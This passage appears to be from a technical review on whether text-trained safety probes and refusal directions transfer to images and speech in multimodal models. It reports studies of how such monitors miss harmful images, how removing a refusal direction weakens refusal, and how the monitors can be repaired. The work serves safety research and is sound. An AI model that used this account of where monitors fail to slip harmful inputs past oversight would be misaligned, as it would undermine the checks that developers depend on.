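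*Internal Activation Revision* (2025) trained a safety probe on each attention head of models that accept images and found the same weakness, with accuracy differing between text-only and multimodal inputs. In *Spot Risks Before Speaking!* (2025), however, linear probes trained on multimodal inputs exceeded 80% accuracy in more than half of the heads. The 65% result therefore isn't a general limit, although the studies used different data and probed different parts of the network.

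Emotion labels are less ambiguous. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify five emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts text, audio and images, and tested each probe on the other two modalities. All six pairings of training and test modality beat the 20% expected by chance. Probes did best when tested on text, with 56% accuracy after training on audio and 57% after training on images, so probes trained on text scored below 56% on images.

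A monitor built on text can lose accuracy on images because the dataset has changed as well as the modality. When the group moved a text probe from one text dataset to another, accuracy fell by 16 points, and it fell by a further 26 when the modality changed. A test has to separate these two effects to identify the right remedy.

### Refusal directions on images and speech

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested another direction, based on a model's own refusals. They subtracted the model's average activation on harmless text requests that it accepted from its average on harmful ones that it refused, then measured how far images moved the activations along this direction.

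In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe images both scored high. When the researchers amplified each activation's component along the refusal direction at one layer, the model refused 96.4% of safe images. Zou and colleagues found that the offset had the opposite effect, with images making requests look too safe. The studies used different models and defined their directions differently, but together they show that a developer can't assume which kind of error the offset will cause.

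To remove the offset, D'Incà and colleagues fed each model images of random colors, averaged the activations, and subtracted this average from the activation for every image input. They then steered the model towards refusal only if the remaining activation had a positive component along the refusal direction. This check amounts to a monitor with a threshold of zero. They tested the method by asking five models to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images.

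| Model | Unsafe images refused, before | Unsafe images refused, after | Safe images refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

Before the change, the models refused at most 0.5% of safe images. The text direction therefore distinguished unsafe images from safe ones in all five models, although they still captioned between a fifth and more than half of the unsafe images. These rates don't measure how many unsafe images the direction failed to detect, because a model can also fail to refuse when the steering is too weak. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%, while the other four models kept theirs.

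The clearest success with another modality comes from speech. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, computed one direction from harmful and harmless typed prompts and another from the same prompts read aloud by a synthetic voice. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the speech direction greatly reduced the model's tendency to refuse harmful speech, and removing the text direction had 99% of that effect. On typed prompts, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.76.

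Speech may be an easy case because the model could transcribe it internally and then process it like typed text, whereas a photograph has no exact transcript. The directions also partly reflected how the prompts were worded, since the harmless ones came from templates. When the harmless prompts were worded naturally, removing the speech direction had only a quarter as much effect.

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. Adding directions calculated from speech was meant to make these models safer, but attacks succeeded more often. Harmful and harmless speech were already far apart in the earliest layers, whereas the typed versions separated only in the intermediate layers. A direction calculated from text refusals such as "I cannot assist with that" worked better, after the researchers removed the main directions along which harmless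 speech varied. The two studies' results don't directly conflict, because they used different models and one removed a direction to weaken refusal while the other added one to strengthen it.

### Steering transfers more easily than monitoring

In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that each generate text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept, such as a happy person and a sad one, and averaged the differences between the activations to get a vector. They did the same with pairs of edited images. They then added each vector to the model's activations while it generated text or images, and another model judged whether the output had changed as intended.

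In UniAR, vectors from text were 84% as effective on images as vectors from images, and vectors from images were 74% as effective on text as vectors from text. But transfer varied widely by concept. Across the three models, emotion transferred almost completely in both directions, while left and right hardly transferred. Good results on one concept therefore don't guarantee that a monitor for another will work.

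The happy–sad vectors from text and images were partly aligned in UniAR's middle layers, with a cosine of 0.47, close to the value in the example above. But there was also a large offset between the modalities. The average vector for happy images was over ten times as far from the average for happy sentences as from the average for sad images.

The arithmetic in Zeng and colleagues' method avoids both problems. Subtracting a sad image from a happy one cancels the offset, because both images contain it. A small cosine weakens a vector's effect, but a researcher can compensate by adding more of the vector. Zeng and colleagues chose the range of strengths separately for each setting, and the usable strengths were larger for transferred vectors. A monitor with a fixed threshold has neither correction, so a text direction can steer a model well on images and still miss harmful images when used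 as a monitor.

The cosine also predicted steering imperfectly, and its rank correlation with transfer was 0.38 across all three models. In one of them, Emu3.5, most cosines were close to zero, but text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did, partly because the image vectors were weak.

### Repairing a text monitor

The arithmetic suggests several repairs, which correct different errors and need different data.

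| Repair | Data it needs | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Set a separate threshold for images | Harmless and harmful images | The offset and the lower scores, but not the lost separation |
| Subtract the average image activation | Neutral or harmless images | The offset |
| Train on text and images | Labelled examples in both modalities | The offset and a wrong direction |
| Read a better-aligned layer | Matched images and texts, without harm labels | A small cosine, if another layer has a larger one |

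**Changing the threshold** is the easiest repair, and it can be necessary even without images. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a text monitor's threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper recommends that developers recalibrate and measure false alarms on their own data. It also found that probes ranked prompts about as well in later versions of a model, although the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. So a moderate angle between two directions can leave the ranking largely intact even if the old threshold no longer works. Recalibration would do little for the models that Zou and colleagues studied, where even a new probe reached only 65%.

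Subtracting the average image activation has the most direct experimental support. When D'Incà and colleagues skipped this step, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones. InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9% of safe images without the step and 10.3% with it.

For a single linear probe, subtracting the average has the same effect as moving the threshold by a fixed amount. This correction can be computed without harmful images, but it can't correct for weak scores. In the example with a cosine of 0.49, a harmful image would still score 0.49 after the correction and stay below 0.6. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, because a smaller positive cosine doesn't change the sign of a score.

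Zou and colleagues remove only the part of the image-induced shift that lies along the safety direction. They keep the rest because it contains visual information. They report better safety on two benchmarks without a loss of general ability. Both methods treat the shift as a simple addition to the activation, which D'Incà and colleagues acknowledge may not always be accurate.

**Training on both text and images** lets a probe learn a new direction, but it gives up a text monitor's main advantage, cheap data. It also doesn't guarantee good results on new images. D'Incà and colleagues compared their method with an existing safety classifier trained on multimodal data. With that classifier, Gemma 3 refused 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones, while Qwen3-VL refused only 20.1% of unsafe ones.

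A safety model that also handles other modalities can be nearly as accurate on text as one specialized in text. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a separate safety model for text, images, video and audio that scored 83.75 out of 100 on detecting harmful text prompts, compared with 84.33 for the best model specialized in text. For speech, developers can easily make training data by having a synthetic voice read labelled text. Images have no equally simple equivalent, because a picture of the written request tests whether a model can read, not whether it can recognize a harmful scene. Labels for deception are probably even harder to obtain, and the transfer studies described here tested harmful requests, emotions and visual properties, not deception.

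Choosing a better layer requires a measure of how well each layer aligns text and images. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) calculates the average cosine similarity between the activations for matched pairs, such as an image and its caption, then subtracts the average for mismatched pairs. The subtraction cancels any offset that adds the same amount to every similarity, and the score would be zero if text and images used separate coordinates, as in the earlier block arrangement. However, the score averages over everything in the images and captions, so a layer with a high score may still align the concept "harmful request" poorly.

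The alignment score was highest at layer 22 of 28 for images in Molmo-7B, and at layer 21 of 32 for speech in LLaMA-Omni. Small classifiers applied to these layers detected harmful inputs with 88% accuracy for images and 93% for speech. The classifiers were trained on image inputs and synthetic speech, so these figures don't measure transfer from text. The group's experiment with languages comes closer to measuring transfer. A classifier trained on half of 73 languages and ciphers averaged 86% accuracy on the natural languages but 73% on the ciphers, where the alignment score was also much lower.

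The best layer for a monitor may be a poor place to intervene. Wang and colleagues found that probes transferred to text worked best at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, but adding an emotion direction there had no more effect than adding a random one. Adding it at four earlier layers together had about 26 times the effect. Much of that difference came from using four layers, since adding it at a single earlier layer had about seven times the effect. The best layer for probes was at quite different depths in the group's two other models, so developers have to measure it separately for each model.
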